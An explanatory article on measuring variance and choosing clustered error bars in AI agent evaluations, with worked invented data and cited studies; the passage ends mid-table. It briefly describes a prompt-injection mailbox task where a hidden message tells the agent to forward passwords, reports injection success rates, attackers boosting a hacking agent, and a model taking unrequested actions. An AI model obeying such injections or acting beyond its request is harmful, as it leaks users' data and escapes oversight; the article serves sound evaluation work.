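# Variance and clustered error bars in AI agent evaluations

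## Tasks, runs and error bars in agent evaluation

In an agent evaluation, an AI agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, usually several times each, and the evaluators report how often it succeeded. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, such as by reading files, clicking buttons, running commands or sending messages. The reported rate is an estimate, because different tasks, or another run of the same tasks, would have given a somewhat different figure. An error bar is a range around the estimate that shows how far off it may be. It is easy to calculate when the attempts are independent, but in agent evaluations they seldom are. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and an error bar that ignores this is too narrow.

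### What an evaluation records

A task is one problem given to the agent, with instructions, a starting state and a grader, which is the logic that decides whether an attempt succeeds. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The guide treats the model and its surrounding software together as the agent being tested, so an old model with a new set of tools is a new agent. It also distinguishes what the agent writes from the outcome. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

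Suppose an agent works in an office mailbox. Its task might be to summarise the week's messages, one of which contains hidden instructions to forward a list of passwords to a stranger (an attack known as prompt injection). At the end, the grader checks the outbox. The environment seed is the number or setting that fixes the variable parts of the environment, such as the names, the other messages and the position of the hostile message among them. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, a seed fixes the hidden starting state, the noise in the agent's observations at each step and any other chance event in the environment.

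An agent can behave differently from run to run even when the environment seed is fixed. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the likely ones. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns off this random choice, but small numerical differences in the computation remain. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one coding task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent issued a different first command in each run, and one run ended in a broken patch while the other solved the task.

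Each run can be scored 1 if the agent did what the evaluation counts as a failure and 0 if it did not. The scores fit in a table with one row per task and one column per run. The data below are invented and cover 40 safety tasks with 10 runs each.

| Task | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
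| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 37 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
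| 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All 40 tasks | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 32 |

The agent failed in 32 of 400 runs, a failure rate of 8%. Each of the ten columns is in effect a small evaluation with one run per task, and the failure rate varies between them. Evaluators who ran each task only once might have published 5% (run 2) or 12.5% (run 7).

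### From the mean to the confidence interval

The mean of a set of outcomes is their sum divided by their number. When failures are coded as 1 and successes as 0, the mean is the failure rate, which is 32/400 = 0.08 for the whole table and 6/10 = 0.6 for task 39.

Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. For task 39, six outcomes lie 0.4 above the mean and four lie 0.6 below it, which gives (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. Where all outcomes are 0 or 1 the sum shortens to p(1 − p), with p the failure rate: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 again. Task 40 has a variance of zero, as do tasks 1 to 30, because nothing changed from one run to the next. (To estimate the variance of a larger population from a sample, statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of outcomes. With 400 outcomes the difference is negligible.)

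The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to sampling. For the mean of n independent outcomes it is √(variance/n), so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. For example, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent a language model the same request 50 times, asking for a program that reproduces a simulated environment. Eighteen of the 50 programs, or 36%, matched the environment exactly. The variance is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, and the standard error is √(0.23/50) = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

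A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The factor is 1.96 because averages of many independent outcomes approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For the 50 requests, the interval is 36% plus or minus 13 points, or 23% to 49%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out these formulas for tests of language models and urged developers to print the standard error beside every score.

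The "95%" describes the method. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, and it can fall far below 95%. If an agent fails in 1% of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in a 20-run evaluation is 0.99 to the power 20, or 82%. The estimate and the calculated standard error are then both zero, and the interval shrinks to a point that misses the true rate, so these "95%" intervals contain the true rate less than one time in five. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that formulas of this kind suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but understate the uncertainty on small, specialised ones. This problem especially affects safety results. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's system card for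 its model Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and the formula would attach no uncertainty to that figure.

Two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't change the odds of the other, as with successive tosses of a coin. Runs of the same task in the invented table are not independent. If we pick one of the 32 failed runs at random and then another run of the same task, the second run is also a failure in 148 of the 288 possible pairs, or 51%. If the second run comes from a different task, it is a failure 7% of the time.

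### The pooled standard error

The quickest way to put an error bar on the 8% is to treat all 400 runs as independent. This gives the pooled standard error, √(0.08 × 0.92/400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 5.3% to 10.7%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes 400 independent outcomes, and the table contains ten runs for each of 40 tasks. It is easy to check how badly this assumption fits. If every run independently had the same 8% chance of failure, the number of failures per task would vary only by chance, and we could calculate how many of the 40 tasks should have none, one, two and so on.

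| Failures in ten runs | Tasks expected if all runs are independent at 8% | Tasks in the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 30 |
| 1 | 15.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 0.2 | 4 |

Task 40 accounts for ten of the 32 failures. If the evaluators ran it an eleventh time, it would almost certainly fail again, and they would learn slightly more about task 40 and almost nothing about tasks they had not tried. The pooled formula still gives that run as much weight as a run of a new task. With a thousand runs per task and the same failure rates, the pooled standard error would drop to 0.14 points and the interval would narrow to between 7.7% and 8.3%, even though the evaluators had tested only the same forty tasks. If they had picked another task that the agent always passes instead of task 40, they would have reported a failure rate of 5.5%. Replacing that one task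 changes the result by 2.5 points, which is nearly two pooled standard errors at ten runs per task.

Miller warned in 2024 that a standard error pooled over all answers is wrong, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows outcomes from the same task to be correlated.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a real pattern similar to the invented one in *cua-speedrun*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop-computer tasks with five seeds each. The agent earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six. Of the 250 runs, 32 fell short of full credit, and 30 of those were on the same six tasks. The average score varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which the researchers attributed to the agent's consistency on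 individual tasks. That standard deviation describes repeated runs on these 50 tasks, not how precisely the score estimates performance on desktop work in general.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports a similar split for a small coding agent, in experiments that AI agents largely built and analysed. The agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and solved 10 every time. Its overall success rate was about 20%. If every task had that success rate and runs were independent, fewer than 25 tasks would have gone unsolved. Bjarnason and colleagues found a less extreme mixture when they ran a coding agent built on the model Devstral-2 ten times on each of 500 tasks. It succeeded in 63.5% of runs. If every task had that success rate, 99% of tasks would have at least one success in five runs and 10% would have five out of five. The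 actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%.

An agent may also fail every run because the task is broken. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. It is reasonable to suspect a similar problem in a safety task like number 40, where the grader might wrongly flag a harmless action every time. Reading a few transcripts settles whether the task or its grader is at fault, which error bars cannot do.

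### Where the variation comes from

One source of variation is the choice of tasks. Evaluators usually want their forty tasks to represent a wider set, the task population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this population as a "question universe" from which the test questions are drawn. Another draw could contain more or fewer tasks like task 40.

Environment settings also add variance. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), repeating a security test of four agents with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts, while using a different seed changed 6.7% to 15.1%. Some verdicts changed even with the same seed, so part of the 6.7% to 15.1% must come from the server that runs the model rather than from the seed.

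With the task and settings fixed, the remaining variance comes from the model's random choice of words, small differences in hardware behavior and, where another language model does the grading, the grader's inconsistency. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides variance more coarsely, into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task, and statisticians can estimate each one's share of the total. The pooled standard error combines all these sources, as if each run used a newly drawn task and new settings.

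### What is at stake for someone relying on the number

Developers publish failure rates in release documents, and other people use them to decide what an agent may access. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more inclined than its predecessor to take actions nobody had asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". In a comparison of models, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against the older Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded 1.4% of the time. Each figure in that comparison came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, with an adaptive attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment. Treating all attempts as independent would give a standard error between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. But if the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, there were only about 22 to 32 environments, and attempts within an environment are not independent, especially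 when the attacker adapts. In *New Report* (February 2026), staff at NIST, the US standards agency, warned that failing to quantify uncertainty accurately can make it "difficult or impossible" to base decisions on benchmark results.

Suppose a company wants the invented agent to handle 10,000 mailbox jobs a month and can tolerate 1,100 failures. The agent could exceed that limit even though the pooled interval's upper end is 10.7%, or 1,070 failures, because the company's mix of jobs may differ from the test's. If jobs like task 40, on which the agent always fails, make up 7.5% of the company's work instead of 2.5% as in the test, and the agent does as well on the rest as it did on the other 39 tasks, the failure rate is 12.7%, or 1,270 failures a month. A random sample of forty tasks from that workload would still contain at most one such task about one time in five.

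## Deciding what the error bar should cover

Evaluators have to decide what they are claiming before they choose a formula for the error bar. A company that wants to know how the invented agent will handle next month's mail needs an error bar that allows for tasks nobody has tested. A developer who reruns the same forty tasks after each software update, to see whether the failure rate has changed, doesn't need to allow for other tasks. Both start from the same 400 runs and the same 8% failure rate, but the company's error bar should be about three times as wide.

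### These tasks, or tasks like them

What the error bar should cover depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. Tasks often come in families that share an origin, such as a template, application or code repository, so there are three possible targets.

| The claim concerns | What stays the same | What changes, so that the error bar must include it |
|---|---|---|
| A rerun of the same benchmark | The tasks, the graders and the technical set-up | The model's random choices, small hardware differences, an inconsistent grader, and any environment seeds that the evaluators redraw |
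| New tasks from known families | The families, and each one's share of the test | All of the above, plus differences between tasks within a family |
| New families | Only the way evaluators find or build families | All of the above, plus differences between families |

For the invented data, if the forty tasks are fixed, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point and the 95% interval runs from 6.1% to 9.9%. If the tasks stand for a wider population, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from 1.8% to 14.2%. The pooled standard error of 1.36 points is too small for new tasks. It is also too large for a rerun of the same forty tasks, because it includes differences between tasks that don't contribute to variation between reruns.

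Random variation between runs alone can hide a small improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked.

A rerun also has to use the same set-up. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. When engineers at Anthropic ran it on their own cluster, their scores did not match the official leaderboard. They concluded that two agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test. The tasks can change as well. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly moved. An interval for reruns applies to only one version of a benchmark, and more runs on the old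 version would not have revealed that shift.

### The unseen population

To generalize to untested tasks, evaluators need to assume something about how the tested tasks relate to them. Miller makes the simple assumption that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The target is then the average score over that population, which Miller identifies with the underlying skill the test is meant to measure. If questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, the assumption is that the groups were drawn at random. Even an agent that always behaves the same way then has an error bar, because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score.

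One objection is that nobody draws benchmark tasks at random. Researchers write or select them, and have good reasons to be selective. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, built a benchmark in which agents write software libraries for other agents to use. They chose the libraries by age, complexity and number of design decisions, and wanted problems in which a library would save a lot of code. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSDESIGNBENCH*, tested agents on 26 engineering design tasks in physics, and included a task only if they had a verified solution and a working grader for it.

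Some maintainers also select tasks based on results. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. The other six were dropped for refusals, published solutions, and quality or compatibility problems, with two tasks in each category. Dropping tasks that every model solves makes sense for a benchmark meant to tell models apart, but it changes what the score estimates. If the evaluators of the invented agent dropped the thirty tasks that it always passes, its failure rate would rise from 8% to 32% without any change in the agent. An interval for new tasks, calculated from the ten that remain, would run from about 14% to 50% and exclude the original 8%.

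### When to cluster

Economists have had a similar argument about whether to cluster standard errors by state, school or village. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the answer depends on how researchers obtained the sample and, in a study of a treatment, on how the treatment was assigned, not on whether outcomes within a cluster are similar.

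Their model of sampling has two stages. Each cluster enters the sample with probability q, and then each unit in the chosen clusters enters with probability p. The usual clustered formula is suited to a q close to zero, when the sample holds a small fraction of the clusters of interest. If q is 1, all of those clusters are already in the data, and sampling gives no reason to cluster the standard errors.

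In an agent evaluation, the tasks are the clusters and the runs are the units. If the claim is only about these forty tasks, then q, the fraction of the population's clusters that were sampled, is 1. If the forty tasks stand for thousands of possible mailbox jobs, q is close to zero. Runs of the same task are equally strongly correlated in both cases, so we can't use that correlation to choose between them.

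In a 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a case where clustering was unnecessary. They created a population of ten million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest. They then drew a random 1% sample, which included units from every cluster. In one sample, the ordinary standard error of the treatment effect was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated samples, confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard error had accurate coverage, while those based on the clustered one were much wider than necessary. A large gap between the two standard errors is therefore not enough reason to report the larger one.

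Evaluators also can't tell from their scores what the error bar should cover. The scores can show that clustering would make a difference, but not whether the population contains tasks that the sample lacks, so someone has to decide what the population is.

### What the interval means for a hand-picked set

One reply to the objection about curated tasks is to make a claim about only the tested tasks, not a wider population of tasks. This doesn't require assuming that the tasks were randomly sampled. However, the result then doesn't apply to any other task, and readers of a safety report will usually want to generalise even if the report states this limit.

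When the population is a real list, researchers can adjust partially for clustering. Abadie and colleagues reject the idea that they must adjust either fully or not at all. Suppose the company's mailbox jobs come in exactly 50 kinds, equally common, and the evaluators picked 40 of them at random. Because only ten kinds remain unseen, the standard error is about 1.7 points, between the 1.0 for fixed tasks and the 3.1 for a very large population.

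Most benchmarks have no such list. Their developers can still define the population as every task they might have written or selected by the same methods. The interval then shows how far the score might move if they built a second set of the same size. This is a modelling assumption, since no random draw took place, and Abadie and colleagues count it as a drawback of such models that researchers must commit to a structure they may find hard to justify. The interval may be too wide if the developers deliberately spread their tasks across topics, because that gives more even coverage than a random draw would. It is too narrow if they write ten variants of one idea and count them as ten tasks.

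Even so, this seems the best reading of a population interval for a hand-picked set. For most claims about deployment, the population interval is a better guide than the rerun interval, because users will bring tasks that the evaluators never tried. It covers the uncertainty from having few tasks, but not any error from having the wrong sort of task, for example if the evaluators kept only tasks that a program can grade. Momeni and colleagues caution that their 26 tasks leave out much of physics-based design, particularly manufacturing and experimental work, and that a score on them is not a general measure of engineering ability.

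### What published error bars cover

Momeni and colleagues also calculated both intervals from the same runs, which shows how much the choice matters. They ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 three times on all 26 tasks, and its average score was 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the data with replacement many times and recalculates the average each time. Redrawing only the runs within each task gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326. Redrawing the tasks as well gave an interval of 0.230 to 0.400, which is eight times as wide.

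The tasks fall into two families, 16 open-ended designs and 10 reconstructions of published devices, and each redrawn set kept the same number from each family. The wider interval therefore accounts for the uncertainty from drawing new tasks from these two families. With only two families, there is little basis for estimating how results would differ on a third.

They add that neither interval predicts the result of one new complete run. The narrow interval estimates the agent's long-run average on these tasks, and the score from a single run varies more than an average of three. The second of their three runs averaged 0.303, just outside that interval.

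Orlanski and colleagues use both kinds of standard error in one table and explain which is which. Their benchmark has 15 library-design tasks, and each agent designs three libraries per task. For the main score, they measure how much a task's three results vary around that task's average, which excludes stable differences between tasks. They do this because tasks differ in expected score and in variability, and because they want to know how much the reported score would fluctuate if they reran this fixed evaluation. For the other columns, such as the share of tests passed and the simplicity of the resulting programs, they give standard errors clustered by task, which they describe as showing variation across problems and runs.

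The two kinds of error bar differ considerably in size. With Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as the designer, the main score is 47.5 with a 95% rerun interval of 46.4 to 48.5, which implies a standard error of about half a point. Simplicity, one component of that score, is 62.7 with a clustered standard error of 1.8. The best designer, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 points above a human-written library. The rerun intervals help to judge whether that lead would hold if the same 15 tasks were run again, but not whether it would hold for 15 other libraries.

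*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports error bars that cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The study measured how much attackers could improve a hacking agent on a small computing budget, using security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. The researchers ran the agent 12 times on each puzzle by default, and resampled the runs within each puzzle but not the puzzles. They acknowledge that the choice of puzzles also adds variance, but leave it out because the distribution of task difficulty was the same in all their experiments.

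This is a reasonable argument for comparing attack strategies on the same puzzles, although a strategy might help with some puzzles more than others. They found that attackers could raise the agent's performance by more than 40% on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, and they argue that cybersecurity risk assessments should allow for such gains. That broader conclusion may well be right, but fixing the puzzles gives it weaker support, because the resulting intervals do not show how much the gain would vary on other puzzles.

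Terminal-Bench is harder to classify because Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes the published figure as a task resolution rate with a 95% confidence interval, which fits any of the three targets. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a critical analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, treats the 89 tasks as a sample and finds that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents could be noise. It attributes this to having too few tasks, since the agents were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would make the intervals about half as wide.

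Holding the tasks fixed would make the error bars narrower still. If an agent solves 65% of the tasks, with five runs each, and 65% of the total variance lies between tasks (the middle of the range in the LessWrong analysis), its 95% interval is plus or minus 8.4 points for new tasks, 4.4 points if all runs count as independent, and 2.6 points for a rerun on the same tasks. The agents in fifth to thirteenth place on the leaderboard all scored between 62% and 67%. The two ends of that group look different from each other on the narrowest interval but are hard to tell apart on the widest.

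### Error bars without labels

The opening chart in the paper by Momeni and colleagues has the caption "Error bars show 95% confidence intervals." For Sonnet 5.5, the interval is plus or minus 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, which reflects differences between tasks. The same caption would also be true of the rerun interval, which is about one point. Readers can work out which interval is shown, because most of the agents attempted each task only once and a single attempt gives no measure of rerun noise, but few people looking at a bar chart will do this.

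Charts from AI companies often give less information. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that Scale AI, a company that runs several leaderboards, prints a "±" beside its averages without saying what it means. Arawjo also complains that the research group Epoch AI labels its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Recent Anthropic results carry the note "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Taken literally, this means the problems stayed fixed and only the runs varied. As Arawjo points out, the note doesn't specify whether the bar shows a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. The difference is large, because a bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the formula is right for the claim.

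The two ambiguities compound each other. If the evaluators of the invented agent resampled runs within tasks and drew one standard error on each side, the bar would run from 7% to 9%. Thirty of the forty tasks would add nothing to its length, because the agent passed all ten runs on each of them and resampling those runs always gives ten passes. The bar would end below the 11% failure rate the company can tolerate, while the 95% interval for new tasks extends to 14.2%.

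## Splitting the variance between tasks and repeated runs

The invented agent has a standard error of 1.0 point for a rerun of the same forty tasks and 3.1 points for new tasks. Both figures come from splitting the variance of the outcomes into a part between tasks and a part between repeated runs of the same task. The standard error for a rerun includes only the variance between runs, while the standard error for new tasks includes both parts.

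### The law of total variance

Suppose each task has a true failure probability p, the rate at which the agent would fail over endless runs of that task. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p over the task population. A single run is scored 1 for failure and 0 for success, so its variance is p(1 − p). The within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the population.

If we draw a task at random and run it once, the outcome has variance B + W, where B is the variance of the task averages and W is the average variance around them. This is the law of total variance. When outcomes are 0 or 1 and the overall failure rate is μ, B is the average of p² minus μ², and W is μ minus the average of p². Their sum is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is the variance in the pooled formula.

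With T runs of the same task, the differences between runs partly average out, so the task's observed failure rate has variance B + W/T. B stays whole because all T runs share the same p. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks then divides everything by n:

variance of the mean = B/n + W/(nT)

Miller gives the same split for language model tests. More runs per task shrink only the second term, W/(nT), so the variance can't fall below B/n. The pooled formula amounts to (B + W)/(nT), which would be correct if every run used a new task. If the claim concerns only the tested tasks, the B/n term doesn't apply and the variance is W/(nT).

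W covers all the variation that a rerun of the same tasks would show, including the effect of any environment seed redrawn for each run. (Seeds that many runs share need separate treatment.)

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is B/(B + W), the share of the variance that lies between tasks. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. If one run of a task fails, the chance that another run of it fails is the overall failure rate plus the ICC times the overall success rate. The invented agent fails 8% of its runs and has an ICC of 0.48, so this chance should be about 0.08 + 0.48 × 0.92, or 52%. Counting the pairs of runs in the table gave 51%.

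### Estimating the two parts

Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate B and W from the observed failure rates. To estimate W, they calculate the variance of each task's outcomes, dividing by T − 1 instead of T, and average the results over the tasks. For a task with observed failure rate r, this variance is r(1 − r) × T/(T − 1).

The obvious estimate of B is the variance of the observed task failure rates, but this is too large. If all forty tasks had a true failure probability of exactly 8%, B would be zero, yet ten runs of each would still produce some tasks with no failures and some with two or three. Luck of this kind adds W/T to the variance of the observed rates, so the unbiased estimate is:

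B = variance of the observed task failure rates − W/T

The subtraction matters most when T is small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested it on pairs of models answering maths questions, with five answers per question. Without the subtraction, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions didn't help because the bias didn't depend on the number of questions.

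If the true B is close to zero, the subtraction can give a negative estimate, which evaluators usually report as zero. The standard error for new tasks doesn't need the subtraction, because the variance of the observed task rates already estimates B + W/T. Dividing that variance by n gives the variance of the mean.

### The invented data, step by step

The forty tasks fall into six groups by number of failures.

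| Failures in ten runs | Tasks | Variance within each task | Squared distance of each task's rate from 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.178 | 0.0144 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.267 | 0.1024 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.2704 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.8464 |

1. The variances within the forty tasks add up to 1.556. Dividing by 40 gives a within-task variance of 0.0389.
2. The squared distances add up to 1.544. Dividing by 39 gives 0.0396, the variance of the observed task rates.
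3. Subtracting 0.0389/10 leaves a between-task variance of 0.0357.
4. The ICC is 0.0357/(0.0357 + 0.0389) = 0.48.
5. For these forty tasks, the standard error is √(0.0389/400) = 0.0099, or 1.0 percentage point.
6. For the task population, it is √(0.0357/40 + 0.0389/400) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The pooled standard error of 1.36 points is 1.4 times too large for a rerun of the same tasks and 2.3 times too small for new tasks. About 90% of the variance in step 6 comes from the choice of tasks, so even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

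These estimates are uncertain. Task 40 contributes more than half of the squared distances in step 2. If the evaluators had instead drawn a task that the agent always passes, the between-task variance would have been 0.0135 and the ICC 0.26. The within-task variance would not have changed, because task 40 also had the same result in every run.

### A rougher way to measure noise between runs

Many papers measure run-to-run noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. In the invented table, the failure rates of the ten columns have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which implies a standard error of 0.8 points for their average. The task-by-task calculation gave a standard error of 1.0 points.

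Both methods estimate the same quantity when runs of different tasks are independent, but the task-by-task estimate varies much less. Wang simulated 100 tasks with five runs each and a 50% chance of success on every run. Over many repetitions, the variance of the estimate based on whole-run scores was about 500 times that of the task-by-task estimate. That case is unusually favourable to the task-by-task method, but with a 10% failure rate on every task the ratio would still be about 30, large enough to justify using the individual outcomes.

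*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports three complete reruns for each of two models, with standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. A language model also graded one fixed set of transcripts three times per model, and the scores varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively. For Kimi 2.6, grading alone appears noisier than complete reruns, which also include grading. Three scores give too rough an estimate to trust that ordering, but the grader's inconsistency is clearly not negligible compared with the agent's.

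### How much real agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues published the largest set of repeated runs in February 2026. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Besides the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs, they found that the standard deviation of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be just noise.

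Even so, the scores varied less than they would have if outcomes were independent. One configuration succeeded in 34.4% of its runs. If each run had independently carried that chance of success, single-run scores on 500 tasks would have had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.5 points, which suggests that about half of the total variance was within tasks and half was between them.

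Nguyen makes the same comparison for the small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks. With four runs per task, the standard error was 1.01 percentage points when calculated from the variation within tasks, against 1.75 from the binomial (pooled) formula. Variation within tasks accounted for only 34% of the binomial variance. Nguyen checked the within-task estimate against two separate sessions in which the unchanged agent attempted the same tasks. The agent solved 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, a difference of 1.2 points. The estimate predicts a typical difference of 1.4 points.

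The smaller error applies only to these 128 tasks. If they are meant to represent a wider population of tasks, Nguyen's figures imply a standard error of about 3 points. Even that is probably too low, because it assumes the tasks are independent, and Nguyen found that tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed or fail together.

In both Nguyen's data and the invented table, a minority of tasks produces all the noise between runs. In Nguyen's data, 35 of the 128 tasks had mixed results over the eight runs of the two sessions. In the invented table, nine of the forty tasks did, and tasks 37, 38 and 39 account for half of the within-task variance.

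In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for unstable tasks. Their benchmark has 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which gives 32 tasks. They chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, because they expected it to be inconsistent, and ran it five times on each task. An overall quality score, which averages automatic checks with ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The automatic pass-or-fail checks contributed 60.5% of its variance.

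| Automatic checks passed in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The variance is concentrated, as Podivilov and colleagues say, but it comes from half of the tasks, which is hardly the small set of unstable tasks they describe. The other half contribute nothing. The counts give a within-task variance of 0.128, a between-task variance of 0.074 and an ICC of 0.37. The ICC is lower than in the invented data, so repeated runs help more on this benchmark.

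Agents that talk to users seem even less predictable. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports that results varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. The ICC for task completion was 0.31 (interval 0.23 to 0.42) on a set of 50 scenarios.

Code written in a single step, without tools, is at the other extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming puzzles and found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, about 80% of the puzzles had the same result in all five attempts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new puzzles and twice the correct width for the same ones. These figures are for one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, and the researchers caution that multi-step agents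 with tools need their own measurements.

### Two formulas to check before reusing

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (December 2025) reports ICCs for two agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search, on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require reasoning and tools. The researchers ran each question 64 times, an unusually large number of repeats, and found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. The paper correctly explains how variance splits between tasks and runs, but two of its formulas don't match that explanation.

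The paper's formula for the standard error divides the variance μ(1 − μ) by all nT runs. This pooled formula contradicts the decomposition the paper gives a few paragraphs later, B/n + W/(nT). On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time. The pooled formula would give an interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, but the interval in the paper's results table is 28.1% to 60.4%, or plus or minus 16 points. The wider interval matches the spread of the 26 question averages, so the researchers evidently did not use their printed formula to calculate it. Anyone who copies the formula will get error bars that are far too narrow.

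The other is the formula for the between-task variance, which uses the variance of the observed task averages without subtracting W/T. With 64 runs the omission hardly matters. With two runs it adds half of the within-task variance to the estimate, and the ICC comes out too high.

The paper's results let us test whether this happened. It lists the ICC calculated from 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 runs, and the ICC falls in every column as runs are added. If the missing subtraction is the cause, we should be able to predict the ICC at 2 runs from the ICC at 64 runs alone.

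| GAIA level and model | Reported ICC, 64 runs | ICC at 2 runs predicted from the missing subtraction | Reported ICC, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
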